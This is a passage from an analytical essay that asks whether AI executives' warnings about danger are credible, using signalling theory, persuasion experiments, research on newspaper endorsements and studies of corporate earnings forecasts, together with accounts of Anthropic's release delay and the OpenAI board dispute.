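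The expert can't credibly report an exact number. If the listener believed him, he would add 0.1 to the true figure, and the listener, knowing this, would stop believing him. But he can credibly say whether the danger is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The listener then responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the expert would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. Below 0.3 he prefers to say "low" and above it he prefers to say "high", so he reports honestly. If he wanted a response at least 0.25 above the true figure, the listener would learn nothing from him.

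In this example, "high" covers more than twice as wide a range as "low", so an alarm from someone inclined to be alarming narrows the possibilities less than a reassurance from him would. The model also gives a reason to expect interested experts to be as vague as the 2023 statement was. A simpler explanation is that the statement's organisers wanted as many signatures as possible, and both explanations could be true.

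An AI executive's bias could run either way. He might want legislators to be alarmed enough to write rules that suit him, and customers to be calm enough to keep buying. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can make a speaker more credible, because an exaggeration that would help him with one audience would hurt him with the other. On this reasoning, a public warning, which investors and customers can hear, deserves more trust than the same warning given privately to a senator, unless investors also welcome the warning.

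There is field evidence that cheap talk can carry information even between strangers with money at stake. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of online bargaining exchanges. Items listed at multiples of $100 attracted offers 8% to 12% lower than other items did, but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Backus, Blake and Tadelis conclude that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will cut the price for a quick sale. Any seller can type a round number for free, but the signal stays honest because it attracts lower offers, and patient sellers would rather wait for a better one.

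A producer's warning might work in the same way if people responded to it by buying less and regulating more. A producer who didn't believe in the danger would dislike that response and keep quiet. If people respond by investing, he has no reason to keep quiet.

### When listeners can check

Some claims are harder to fake because listeners can verify them. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can prove how good their products are. These sellers can keep quiet but can't lie.

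Suppose five companies make heaters with true safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers pay more for safer heaters. If no company published its score, buyers would assume the average, 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 would gain by publishing. The remaining three would average 2, so the company with 3 would publish. The last two would average 1.5, so the company with 2 would publish. Only the company with the worst heater has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers correctly infer from its silence that its heater is the worst.

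The argument holds only if publishing is cheap, lies are easy to detect, and buyers are sceptical enough to assume the worst when a company stays silent. Buyers must also know that the company has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some companies might have nothing to report, those with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

In this model a producer's silence suggests danger, whereas in the earlier table of likelihood ratios it made danger less likely. The table concerned companies that don't issue a warning, which they would probably have issued if their product were dangerous. This model concerns companies that withhold a test result, which they would gladly have published if it were good. If an AI company usually publishes the result of a certain safety test for each new system but leaves it out for the latest one, listeners have good reason to suspect a bad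 result. The absence of Meta's leaders from the 2023 statement gives no similar ground for suspicion, because nobody could have proved or disproved the claim they declined to sign.

A warning can also serve the company's interest. A company that wants buyers and investors to think its model is powerful will eagerly publish a frightening test result. To judge whether a published result was an admission, a reader therefore has to know which audience the company cared about. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning that silence suggests unfavourable information still helps readers interpret a company's decision to publish nothing. Researchers have also examined this prediction in companies' forecasts of their own profits.

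### Promises and payments

A government that would back down can threaten war as easily as one that would fight, so the threat alone is cheap talk. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways a leader can make the threat credible. He can tie his hands by making a public commitment that his own citizens will punish him for abandoning. Or he can sink costs by immediately spending money he can't recover whatever happens, for example on mobilising troops.

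In Fearon's model, leaders don't bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. An honest leader loses nothing extra by tying his hands, because he was going to keep his word anyway and only a bluffer would be penalized. This is an example of Penn and Számadó's point that honest signallers need not suffer.

Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that mobilising troops both costs money and improves the chance of winning, so a leader who has mobilised has more reason to fight. In his model, bluffing becomes possible. Similarly, if an AI company's safety research also makes its products more reliable, the company has bought something useful, and the spending is weaker evidence that it fears its own products.

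Fearon's distinction shows that most warnings lack a commitment the speaker could be punished for breaking. A threat is about what the speaker will do, so people can punish him if he doesn't carry it out, but a warning is about the world. An executive who says that AI might cause human extinction has promised nothing, and he can go on building it without contradicting himself. He ties his hands only if he adds a promise, for instance that his company will stop if a model passes a stated threshold. Even then, the promise binds him only as far as customers, staff or governments would punish him for breaking it and he can't quietly rewrite it. One critic wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after Anthropic revised its safety policy there were "no commitments, only statements of intent".

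### "Decoding Intentions"

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), to help policymakers judge what governments and companies intend to do with AI. They defined costly signals as statements or actions that will damage the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if he backs down. That definition fits tied hands better than it fits Spence's students, who spend time and money on their education before anyone hires them.

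They added two mechanisms to Fearon's two, both from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong. The examples in the table's third column are theirs, and the last column applies each mechanism to a producer's warning.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples from CSET | A producer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if he breaks his word | Public commitments to test AI models; votes in international bodies | A promise to stop selling at a stated level of danger |
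| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Licensing and registration rules; large investments in testing facilities | Money already spent on safety tests |
| Installment costs | In the future, over time | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools to account for AI chips | Revenue lost during each month of a delay |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but he can earn it back | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret | Safety research that later improves the product |

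Reducible costs are the weakest of the four as evidence of fear. A company that expects to recover the whole cost would accept it even if it weren't afraid. The amount it expects to recover works like the hidden benefit b, so only the rest of the cost is informative.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner examined three areas: military AI, governments' promises to build AI that respects democratic values, and companies' release of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In the third, they compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and the company's tests. Producing the card took time and money, and it disclosed faults that could embarrass the company. But they thought the card was less successful as a signal of commitment to safety, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

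Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. "Decoding Intentions" (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) argues that the delay showed Anthropic would stay out of the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off. The paper classes the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost.

The delay seems better evidence than a signature. A company that saw no danger in a race would have had every reason to release Claude. Dario Amodei later gave the same explanation for the delay in a podcast interview reported by NDTV, saying Anthropic had feared setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said the company lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

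There are three reasons for caution, however. First, the size of the sacrifice became clear only after ChatGPT succeeded. Few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less. A court would consider the harm Anthropic could foresee, and nobody outside the company knows what that was.

The delay may also have had hidden benefits. A reputation for caution can attract researchers and wary corporate customers, and Amodei's account of the sacrifice adds to that reputation. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that Anthropic was not trying to recoup its losses by winning a larger share of the market. But a costly signal should help outsiders infer a company's motives, so Imbrie, Daniels and Toner can't assume those motives when they interpret the signal.

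The last difficulty is what *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls fakeability, meaning how easily someone can send a signal without performing the action behind it. Any company with a late product can say that it waited on principle. Outsiders can tell whether it did only if they know that the product existed and worked, and few people outside Anthropic could have known that in 2022.

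### The paper and OpenAI's board

Toner was on OpenAI's board when *Decoding Intentions*, which she co-wrote, was published. The board controlled the company on behalf of a non-profit organisation and could dismiss Sam Altman. The paper praised a competitor's caution and criticised OpenAI by comparison.

According to a New York Times report, reprinted in the Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, Altman phoned Toner and told her that the paper "could cause problems". The US Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating how OpenAI collected data. Toner answered that the paper was merely academic, and Altman accepted her offer to write an apology to the board. He then e-mailed OpenAI's executives to say that he had reprimanded her and didn't feel they agreed about "the damage of all this". The Week's *Who is Helen Toner?* (2023) also quotes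 the e-mail: "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

Accounts of what happened next differ. People with knowledge of the conversations told the Times that Altman had called other directors and said that one of them, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner to leave the board. McCauley told her colleagues that this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said that the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner later accused Altman, in a podcast interview, of lying to other directors to push her out.

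The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had agreed terms for his return and Toner had agreed to leave the board. It would be wrong to say that the paper caused his dismissal. Toner said in 2024 that the directors were already talking seriously about firing him when the dispute over the paper began. In 2026 she testified at the trial of Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. She said there had been "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (AP, 2026). Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026), but its verdict didn't settle whether Toner's account of the boardroom was right.

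Toner's criticism resembled a statement against interest in some ways. She was a director of the company she criticised, and she risked her seat and her relations with its chief executive. But publishing such research was part of her other job, at Georgetown, and her offer to apologise suggests that she hadn't expected so much trouble. If she didn't foresee the trouble, it adds little to her credibility.

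Altman's e-mail is more useful, because it records what an AI executive told colleagues about a statement he thought would hurt his company. In May he had signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction, but in October he was worried about a few paragraphs that compared his company's caution unfavourably with a rival's. This suggests that a general warning about a whole industry does a company less harm than a specific criticism that a regulator could use against it. However, this is only one e-mail, and Altman wrote it during a federal investigation, when almost any criticism might have seemed damaging.

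## Do people believe speakers who argue against their own interest?

The employers in Spence's model know what education costs each kind of worker, so they draw the right conclusion from a worker's education. Ordinary listeners usually have only a rough idea of what a speaker stands to lose. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether people still find a speaker more believable when he seems to argue against his own interest. They mostly do, though the effect is often modest and can fade within a week.

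### The early experiments

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The speaker argued for stronger courts in some versions and weaker ones in others. The convict was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

The experimenters invented the convict, and even a real one would have risked very little, because an opinion in an interview doesn't lengthen anyone's sentence. A court would not call his remark a statement against interest. Readers gave him credit for arguing against the interest he appeared to have, because they expected a convict to want weak courts.

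Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes an experiment she ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken on what listeners infer about such speakers. Participants read about a small town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the quick change. Some participants learned that he had worked with industrial interests, others with environmental ones. His audience was made up either of company workers or of environmentalists and people who lived off tourism.

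The lawyer's background and audience gave participants different reasons for doubt. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken called it a knowledge bias when an environmental past might have distorted his view of the facts, and a reporting bias when he might be telling an audience of environmentalists what they wanted to hear. When the speech matched what participants expected, those who suspected a knowledge bias thought him sincere but mistrusted his position, while those who suspected a reporting bias mistrusted his position and thought him insincere. In both cases he was less persuasive than a lawyer who went against expectations, such as one who praised the quick change to the company's own workers.

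The participants were in effect judging sincerity separately from accuracy. Altman was already writing about the threat in 2015, so he resembles the lawyer with the environmental past. Listeners could think that lawyer was sincere without trusting his view of the facts.

Wood explains these judgments with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Listeners are less likely to think a speaker said something because it was true if his background or audience would also explain it. They are more likely to think so if his background and audience should have pushed him the other way.

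Wood lists about ten earlier studies, the oldest from 1942, in which speakers who defied expectations generally seemed more honest and were more persuasive. The effect did not always appear. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them just as well as a speaker about whom they had no expectations. Her explanation is that few experimenters had checked what their participants expected the speaker to say, so some statements meant to be surprising may not have been.

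### Why a biased adviser can be the most useful one

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that trusting a speaker for going against his own side can be more than a crude rule of thumb, because a perfectly rational person could do much the same. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where the usual view was that good advisers are neutral. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the harm a proposal would do in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

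Suppose three advisers can each warn a minister that a project is dangerous. The enthusiast likes such projects, so he warns about only 30% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. The rates are 80% and 20% for the neutral adviser, and 95% and 70% for the pessimist. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratios of their warnings, which are 6, 4 and about 1.4. If the minister initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a project is dangerous, a warning should raise that to 60% if it comes from the enthusiast, 50% from the neutral adviser and 25% from the pessimist.

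If the minister will cancel a project only when he thinks it more likely than not to be dangerous, only the enthusiast's warning, of the three, can make him cancel. A minister who favours a project may therefore be acting rationally when he consults people who share his view. Psychologists call this practice selective exposure and often treat it as a failing. Calvert stresses in his abstract that the result doesn't depend on biased advice being cheaper or more pleasant to hear.

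The enthusiast keeps quiet about 70% of the dangerous projects, so his silence should lower the minister's belief that a project is dangerous only from 20% to 16%. The pessimist's silence should lower it to 4%, which makes him the better source of reassurance.

This assumes that the minister knows which adviser is which. If he mistakes the pessimist for an enthusiast, he will raise his belief to 60% when the evidence justifies only 25%.

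### Newspaper endorsements

American newspapers have traditionally endorsed presidential candidates, and many have a well-known political leaning. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used these endorsements to test whether voters discount advice from a biased source.

In their model, a newspaper gets a noisy signal of how much better the Democrat is than the Republican. It endorses the Democrat if the signal is above a threshold p, which is low for a left-leaning paper and high for a right-leaning one. Readers see only the endorsement, so they learn only which side of the threshold the signal fell on. A Democratic endorsement should improve readers' opinion of the Democrat in proportion to φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p)), and a Republican endorsement should lower it in proportion to φ(p) / Φ(p), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution.

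Knight and Chiang estimated each paper's leaning from its owner and from its readers' preferences before the endorsement. The second column below gives their estimates for the 2000 election. The other two columns are calculated from the formulas, in arbitrary units.

| Newspaper | Chance of endorsing the Democrat | Effect of a Democratic endorsement | Effect of a Republican endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
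| New York Times | 90% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Washington Post | 54% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Dallas Morning News | 17% | 1.5 | 0.3 |

A Republican endorsement from the New York Times would be nine times as informative as a Democratic one because it is one-ninth as likely. Weighted by their likelihood, the two effects have to cancel out, because if readers could expect the endorsement to move them towards the Democrat on average, they should already have moved.

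Knight and Chiang tested the model on surveys of 32,014 people during the 2000 and 2004 campaigns, comparing readers interviewed before their paper's endorsement with readers interviewed afterwards. They estimated that the New York Times's endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 and the Dallas Morning News's endorsement of George W. Bush each persuaded less than 1% of the paper's readers to switch. Surprising endorsements, from the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times, persuaded about 3%. When Knight and Chiang treated all endorsements as equally credible, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

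The result held without the most ideological readers, who are the hardest to sway, and was stronger among moderates. It was weaker when each newspaper's readers could have their own trend in opinion. It was no longer statistically significant for the 2000 election alone, or when a paper's leaning was estimated from the residents of its area instead of its readers. There is decent evidence that voters discount for bias, but 3% of readers is not many, and newspapers' leanings are much better known than the motives of most chief executives.

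*Surprise me if you can* (Casas, Fawaz and Trindade, 2014) measures how newspaper endorsements affected the prices of bets at Intrade, an online prediction market, during the last 100 days of the 2008 and 2012 election campaigns. It separates surprising endorsements, which break with the party the newspaper has historically supported, from incoherent ones, which conflict with the political language of the newspaper's own articles. The study measures that language by comparing it with each party's language in Congress.

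Surprising newspaper endorsements had a large effect on the betting odds on Intrade, and incoherent ones had none. The Chicago Tribune had a Republican history, but by 2008 its language resembled the Democrats', so Casas and colleagues predicted a very large effect from its endorsement of Barack Obama. On Calvert's argument, an endorsement of Obama by a paper that still sounded Republican should have been at least as persuasive. Traders apparently found such an endorsement confusing, or didn't think voters would believe it, but their bets are only an indirect measure of what voters think.

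This finding should worry AI companies, whose warnings often conflict with their other publications. A company that advertises its assistant's usefulness for most of the year, then warns that the technology might end humanity, may be giving the public an incoherent endorsement.

### Politicians who help the other side

Combs and Keller ran three studies, reported in *Politicians and trustworthiness* (2010), of a milder way of acting against one's own interest. Participants saw a candidate either praise an opponent or do something more usual, such as attack the opponent or praise himself. They found the candidate who praised his opponent more trustworthy and were more willing to consider voting for him. Participants' party affiliations did not limit the effect.

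Adam Berinsky tested whether unlikely sources could counter a false rumour that was already circulating. During the debate over President Obama's health care reform, opponents claimed that "death panels" of officials would decide whether old or disabled people deserved treatment. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015) describes an online experiment from May 2010 in which participants read one of several news stories about the claim. *How to Handle Rumors*, a brief from the research network EGAP, puts the sample at 1,701. One story gave only the rumour, and another added corrections from the American Medical Association and a pensioners' organisation. Two more stories also quoted a politician denying the rumour, either the Republican senator John Isakson or the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer. A control group read nothing.

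Among people who had read nothing, 50% rejected the rumour that the reform would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with officials, compared with 58% of those who read the Republican's denial. All the corrections worked about equally well in the full sample, but the Republican's worked best among the 876 participants who passed two attention tests, for both Democrats and Republicans. Berinsky argues that people were therefore not just following their own party's leaders.

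Berinsky's figures are weaker than his conclusions in a 2017 policy brief, where he wrote that the lessons were clear and that politicians who speak against their partisan interests are "viewed as credible sources by citizens across the ideological spectrum". Even among attentive participants, the difference between the Republican's and the Democrat's denials was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), and the comparisons within each party used small groups. The politicians' words also differed, because Berinsky took them from real quotations. When he questioned attentive participants again about a week later, the Republican's denial was still the most effective, but the differences between the groups were no longer significant. In a second experiment that autumn with 1,000 people, the advantage of the Republican correction had again shrunk after a month.

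Isakson was also arguing against his own interest less than his party label suggests. He had helped draft the end-of-life care provisions that the rumour distorted, as had Blumenauer, so he was defending his own work. A participant who noticed only that Isakson was a Republican would have given him too much credit, just as a listener might give an AI executive too much credit because he runs an AI company.

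### Where the effect weakens

In two experiments reported in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) found that a highly credible speaker was sometimes more persuasive than a less credible one, sometimes equally persuasive and sometimes less persuasive, depending partly on listeners' prior opinions. Wood argued that if a claim is far enough from listeners' own opinions, as warnings of extinction are for many people, they will not find it plausible that the speaker is making it because it is true. They will look for another explanation, however little the speaker seems to gain.

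Suspicion can even reverse a message's effect. Some studies of American voters found that negative information about a candidate strengthened the opinions of people who already liked him. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) showed that a rational voter could react this way if he suspected that the source was trying to mislead him, although researchers had often taken the reaction as a sign of bad reasoning. A critic who regards AI companies as dishonest could likewise become less afraid of AI after hearing their warnings. That reaction is reasonable only if the companies, like the used-car dealer described earlier, tend to say the opposite of the truth.

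People may also fail to recognise the speaker's interest, and telling them about it does not always help. *Biased advice*, a study of how laypeople use experts with conflicts of interest, found that disclosing the conflict can make laypeople's decisions worse when the advice wasn't biased. Laypeople did better when they could also consult an adviser without a conflict, but they were poor at judging when they needed one. So telling the public that an AI executive owns shares may lead some people to discard a sound warning.

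The effect of a speaker's credibility can fade with time. In Hovland and Weiss's *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), people at first discounted material from sources they considered untrustworthy, but later stopped connecting the material with its source and came to accept it. If this happens with AI warnings, a listener who dismissed an executive's talk of extinction as marketing may later remember the claim but forget why they dismissed it. Any credit the executive earned for speaking against his interest should fade for the same reason.

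### Would people believe an AI executive?

The speakers in these studies were a convict, candidates for office, members of Congress and newspapers, and most people could guess what each ought to want. People disagree about what an AI executive wants, as the reactions to Hubinger's post showed. More frightening statements won't settle whether his warning deserves the weight of the enthusiast's or only that of the pessimist's, because that depends on how the AI business works.

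Altman's warnings are also less surprising now, after years of repetition, than they were in 2023. By Knight and Chiang's logic, he has become like a newspaper that endorses the same party at every election, and he would now tell people more by saying that the danger had receded. None of Meta's leaders signed the 2023 statement, so a similar warning from them would deserve more attention than another from OpenAI, as long as Meta's interests hadn't changed.

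These are inferences from research on other speakers. A direct test would show people the 2023 statement attributed to different speakers, such as the chief executive of an AI company, a university scientist and an engineer who had left the company. It would ask participants what they expected each speaker to say and what they thought the speaker stood to gain, and it would measure their belief in the danger separately from their trust in the speaker. It would also repeat the questions a few weeks later, because Berinsky's effects faded quickly.

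### Staging a sacrifice

In Combs and Keller's studies, candidates who praised their opponents became more attractive to voters. The praise was therefore not against their interest, at least once people had noticed this effect. A politician who knows about it can praise opponents to win support, and an executive who finds that people admire him for warning about his own product can give such warnings to gain admiration.

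The earlier model of a warning with a hidden benefit shows how far this can go. In this version, the cost of a warning is still 5 and the benefit from publicity and the like is still 3. Half of all executives believe in the danger and always warn. Speakers also get a reward for seeming honest, proportional to the public's confidence that they mean what they say. If listeners judge correctly, the outcome depends on how much full confidence would be worth to a speaker.

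| Value of the public's full confidence | Non-believers who warn | Chance that a person who warns is a believer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | None | 100% |
| 2.5 | 25% | 80% |
| 3.2 | 60% | 63% |
| 4 or more | All | 50% |

In the middle rows, non-believers warn just often enough that they gain nothing by pretending. The public trusts warnings less as more non-believers pretend, so pretending would be worthwhile if fewer did it but not if more did. In the last row, a warning is no evidence of what the speaker believes, because admiration for candour has made pretending so attractive.

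Real listeners probably don't always judge accurately what a speaker stands to lose, since the readers in Walster, Aronson and Abrahams's study gave credit to a convict who had lost nothing. This makes faking a warning more profitable. An executive who wanted to fake one would look for a harm that seems large to the public but costs his company little. A warning about the distant future of the whole industry would suit him better than an admission that his current product had injured a customer.

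## Are companies' announcements of bad news reliable?

The experiments on persuasion measured whether people believed a speaker who seemed to argue against his own interest, but not whether they were right to believe him. Managers' profit forecasts can be checked against what happened. A manager predicts earnings for the quarter or the year, and some months later the accounts show how close he came.

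Until 1973 the US Securities and Exchange Commission kept managers' forecasts out of company filings because it thought market forces were too weak to make managers forecast truthfully, according to Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*. The commission began allowing them because investors found them useful and asked for them.

A forecast is bad news if it falls below what the market expected. Managers usually want a high share price, and they are more likely to lose their jobs after missing the market's expectations. A forecast of poor earnings therefore looks like a statement against interest, unlike a forecast of good earnings, which looks self-serving.

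### Which forecasts investors act on

Hutton, Miller and Skinner (2003), in *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts*, looked at what managers said alongside their forecasts. Some added "soft talk", meaning general remarks that nobody could test, and others added verifiable predictions, such as a figure for future revenue. Bad-news forecasts moved share prices with or without these statements, but good-news forecasts moved them only when accompanied by verifiable predictions.

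Managers seem to have understood that good news needs support to be believed. They used soft talk about equally often with good and bad news, but were more likely to attach verifiable predictions to good news. These predictions help because they give outsiders more chances to show that a manager was wrong. A manager who forecasts sales and costs as well as a profit of $2 a share gives them three numbers to check instead of one, and the three have to be consistent.

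Miller, one of Hutton's co-authors, reviews the research in *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?* (2009) and attributes the difference to incentives. Investors distrust good news because managers often have reasons to be optimistic, but find bad news credible because managers have little reason to invent it. Analysts similarly ignore good news from companies in financial trouble and sometimes overreact to their bad news. But Miller also describes studies from 1984 in which forecasts moved expectations both up and down, which suggests that investors found both kinds of news credible.

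A fall in price reflects what investors believed, which may differ from what was true. A larger reaction to bad news doesn't prove that investors trusted it more, because managers may have saved it up. Suppose a manager receives one piece of news worth +$1 a share and three worth −$1 each. He announces the good news at once and holds back the bad news until he has to release it all together. The price rises by $1 and later falls by $3, even though investors fully believed both announcements. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, predicted that if managers did this, prices would fall more on bad news than they rose on good news. They found this pattern and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. The bad news they examined was dividend cuts and managers' forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a review from NYCU, a Taiwanese university.

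Another possibility is that investors suspect the truth is worse than the announcement. Helen Hurwitz, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, compared forecasts with the earnings companies later reported. Kiplinger's *Bad News on Earnings?* reports her finding that bad-news forecasts were significantly more likely than good-news forecasts to overestimate earnings, because managers were trying to soften the blow. She argued that the strong price reaction reflects this lower credibility. Investors mark the shares down further than the forecast justifies because, as Accounting Today's *Pessimistic forecasts leave bad taste* paraphrases it, the actual news could be worse.

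Hurwitz's work, though a conference paper, bears most directly on whether bad news is reliable, because she checked managers' forecasts against results. Managers who warned that profits would disappoint were generally right, but they understated by how much. Some of Miller's sources found that share prices fall too far on the day of a short-term warning and gradually recover over the following quarter. Both findings could be correct if investors expect managers to understate bad news but slightly overestimate how much they do so.

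If producers' warnings followed this pattern, they would understate the danger, whereas critics accuse AI executives of overstating it. But this assumes that producers want to keep people calm, as managers with poor results do.

### Why managers volunteer bad news, and why they hide it

*Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) argues that managers have reasons to announce poor earnings early, even though the share price will then fall sooner. If the price collapses on the day of the results, investors who bought the week before may sue, claiming that managers knew and kept quiet. Fund managers and analysts may also stop trusting company managers who did not warn them.

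The evidence that the risk of lawsuits makes companies' bad news reliable is mixed. Miller reports that early disclosure reduces the chance and size of a payout, but that researchers disagree about whether it makes a lawsuit less likely. Hurwitz found that companies at higher risk of lawsuits issued more bad-news forecasts. Yet the risk made only the good-news forecasts less optimistic. Accounting Today's *Study finds investors distrust negative forecasts* quotes her as saying it had "no effect on bad-news management forecasts". So fear of lawsuits seems to make managers disclose bad news more often, but not admit everything.

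A manager who volunteers bad news may also be giving up very little. Short-term forecasts are mostly bad news, and the news will soon appear in the accounts anyway. Reginald Harris was in a similar position when he confessed, because the police had already found the cocaine in his car. Nothing similar forces an AI company to reveal what it believes about the distant future, so a company that admits it fears extinction has conceded something it could have kept to itself. For the same reason, nobody will correct the company if it exaggerates.

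When managers can hide bad news, many seem to do so. Researchers can't see what managers know, so Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, took unusually high short interest (the volume of bets that a company's shares will fall) as a sign that managers had private bad news. The higher it was, the less bad news companies disclosed. This finding depends on the assumption that the people betting against a company have guessed what its managers know, although Bao and colleagues ran tests to support it.

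By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, companies shouldn't be able to hide bad news by staying silent unless investors are unsure whether there is any news to hide. In 2000 the United States adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which stops companies from telling favoured analysts important news before the public. Stephen Baginski and his co-authors found that managers still delayed bad news afterwards, according to the University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*. Earlier researchers had overstated the rule's success because they hadn't allowed for managers' switch from forecasting single figures to ranges.

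Paying managers in shares could encourage them to disclose more or to hide bad news. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* cites evidence that managers with more equity disclose more, but it also interprets Kothari and colleagues' results as a sign that such managers hide bad news because they fear a short-term fall in the share price.

Bad news about a whole industry is harder to hide, since any company in it can reveal the news. Outlook Business' *Mum is the word* reports that Rogers, Catherine Schrand and a third colleague looked for industries whose members had tacitly agreed to keep quiet. They found only 11 to 18 suspected cases among 735 combinations of industry and year. In some of those cases, sales growth was lower and write-offs were larger two years later.

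### How a falling share price can pay the person who causes it

Bad news can also benefit the manager who announces it. The clearest case involves stock options, which let an executive buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. That price is usually the market price on the day the company awards the options, so the executive gains if the share price is low that day and high when he uses them.

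In an invented example, a company's shares trade at $50, and its chief executive knows about a weak quarter that will lower the price by $3. The company will award him 65,000 options on 1 May, and he can announce the weak quarter shortly before or after that date. Some years later the shares reach $60 and he exercises the options.

| | Announces before the award | Announces after the award |
|---|---|---|
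| Price at which he may buy | $47 | $50 |
| Share price once the news is out | $47 | $47 |
| Share price when he exercises | $60 | $60 |
| Gain per option | $13 | $10 |
| Gain on 65,000 options | $845,000 | $650,000 |

He makes an extra $195,000 by announcing the news early. The news is true in both columns, and by the end of May other shareholders' shares are worth $47 each either way.

David Aboody and Ron Kasznik studied 2,039 share option awards that 572 companies made to their chief executives between 1992 and 1996. They chose companies that awarded options on nearly the same date every year, so that executives couldn't have moved the award to a day when the price was low. Buell (1999) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that companies were more likely to disclose bad news before the award and tended to keep good news until after it. Share prices rose after the award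 dates.

Aboody and Kasznik calculated that each $1 off the exercise price made an option worth about 68 cents more, or $44,200 on an average award of 65,000 options. The figure is less than a dollar because the options pay off only later, and only if the share price is then high enough. Kasznik said this delay exposes executives to less legal liability than other kinds of insider trading would, and called the practice "a gray area".

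An executive who wants to buy shares has a similar motive. Cheng and Lo (2006), in *Insider trading and voluntary disclosures*, found that managers who planned to buy issued more bad-news forecasts, and that the link was stronger for chief executives than for other managers. These managers bought fewer shares before the forecasts and more afterwards. Cheng and Lo found no change in the forecasts of managers who planned to sell, probably because investors are more likely to sue over insiders' sales. Miller adds that managers who trade before revealing important news risk an insider-trading case, but he knew of no such liability for those who wait until the news is out.

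The buyer's profit depends more on the quality of the news than the option holder's does. If he announces a $3 problem that is real and lasting, he pays $47 for shares worth $47 and has only avoided overpaying. He profits if the market overreacts, if he has exaggerated, or if he has held back good news. Cheng and Lo found that such managers make more bad-news forecasts. They may be inventing problems, or they may be revealing real ones they would otherwise have hidden. In the second case, a hidden benefit has made them more candid, as it did for the believer in the earlier model who would otherwise have stayed silent.

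Executives who plan to keep the shares they get by exercising stock options also have a reason to want a low share price that day, because they usually owe income tax on the difference between that price and what they pay. *Voluntary disclosures and the exercise of CEO stock options* reports that bad-news announcements were larger and more frequent before such exercises, and that good news was more common before exercises in which the executive sold the shares at once. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate accounting, generally reduced this behaviour but did not end it.

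Some bad news helps the company as well as the executive. Analysts' expectations are more accurate for companies that give them guidance, but also more pessimistic, and Miller suspects that managers sometimes aim low to beat the forecast. Rogers and Stocken studied 600 companies between 1996 and 2000, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They found that companies in industries with few competitors forecast more pessimistically. This may be because gloomy forecasts discourage new competitors. An AI executive who stresses how dangerous and costly his business is might discourage them too.

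### What carries over to warnings about danger

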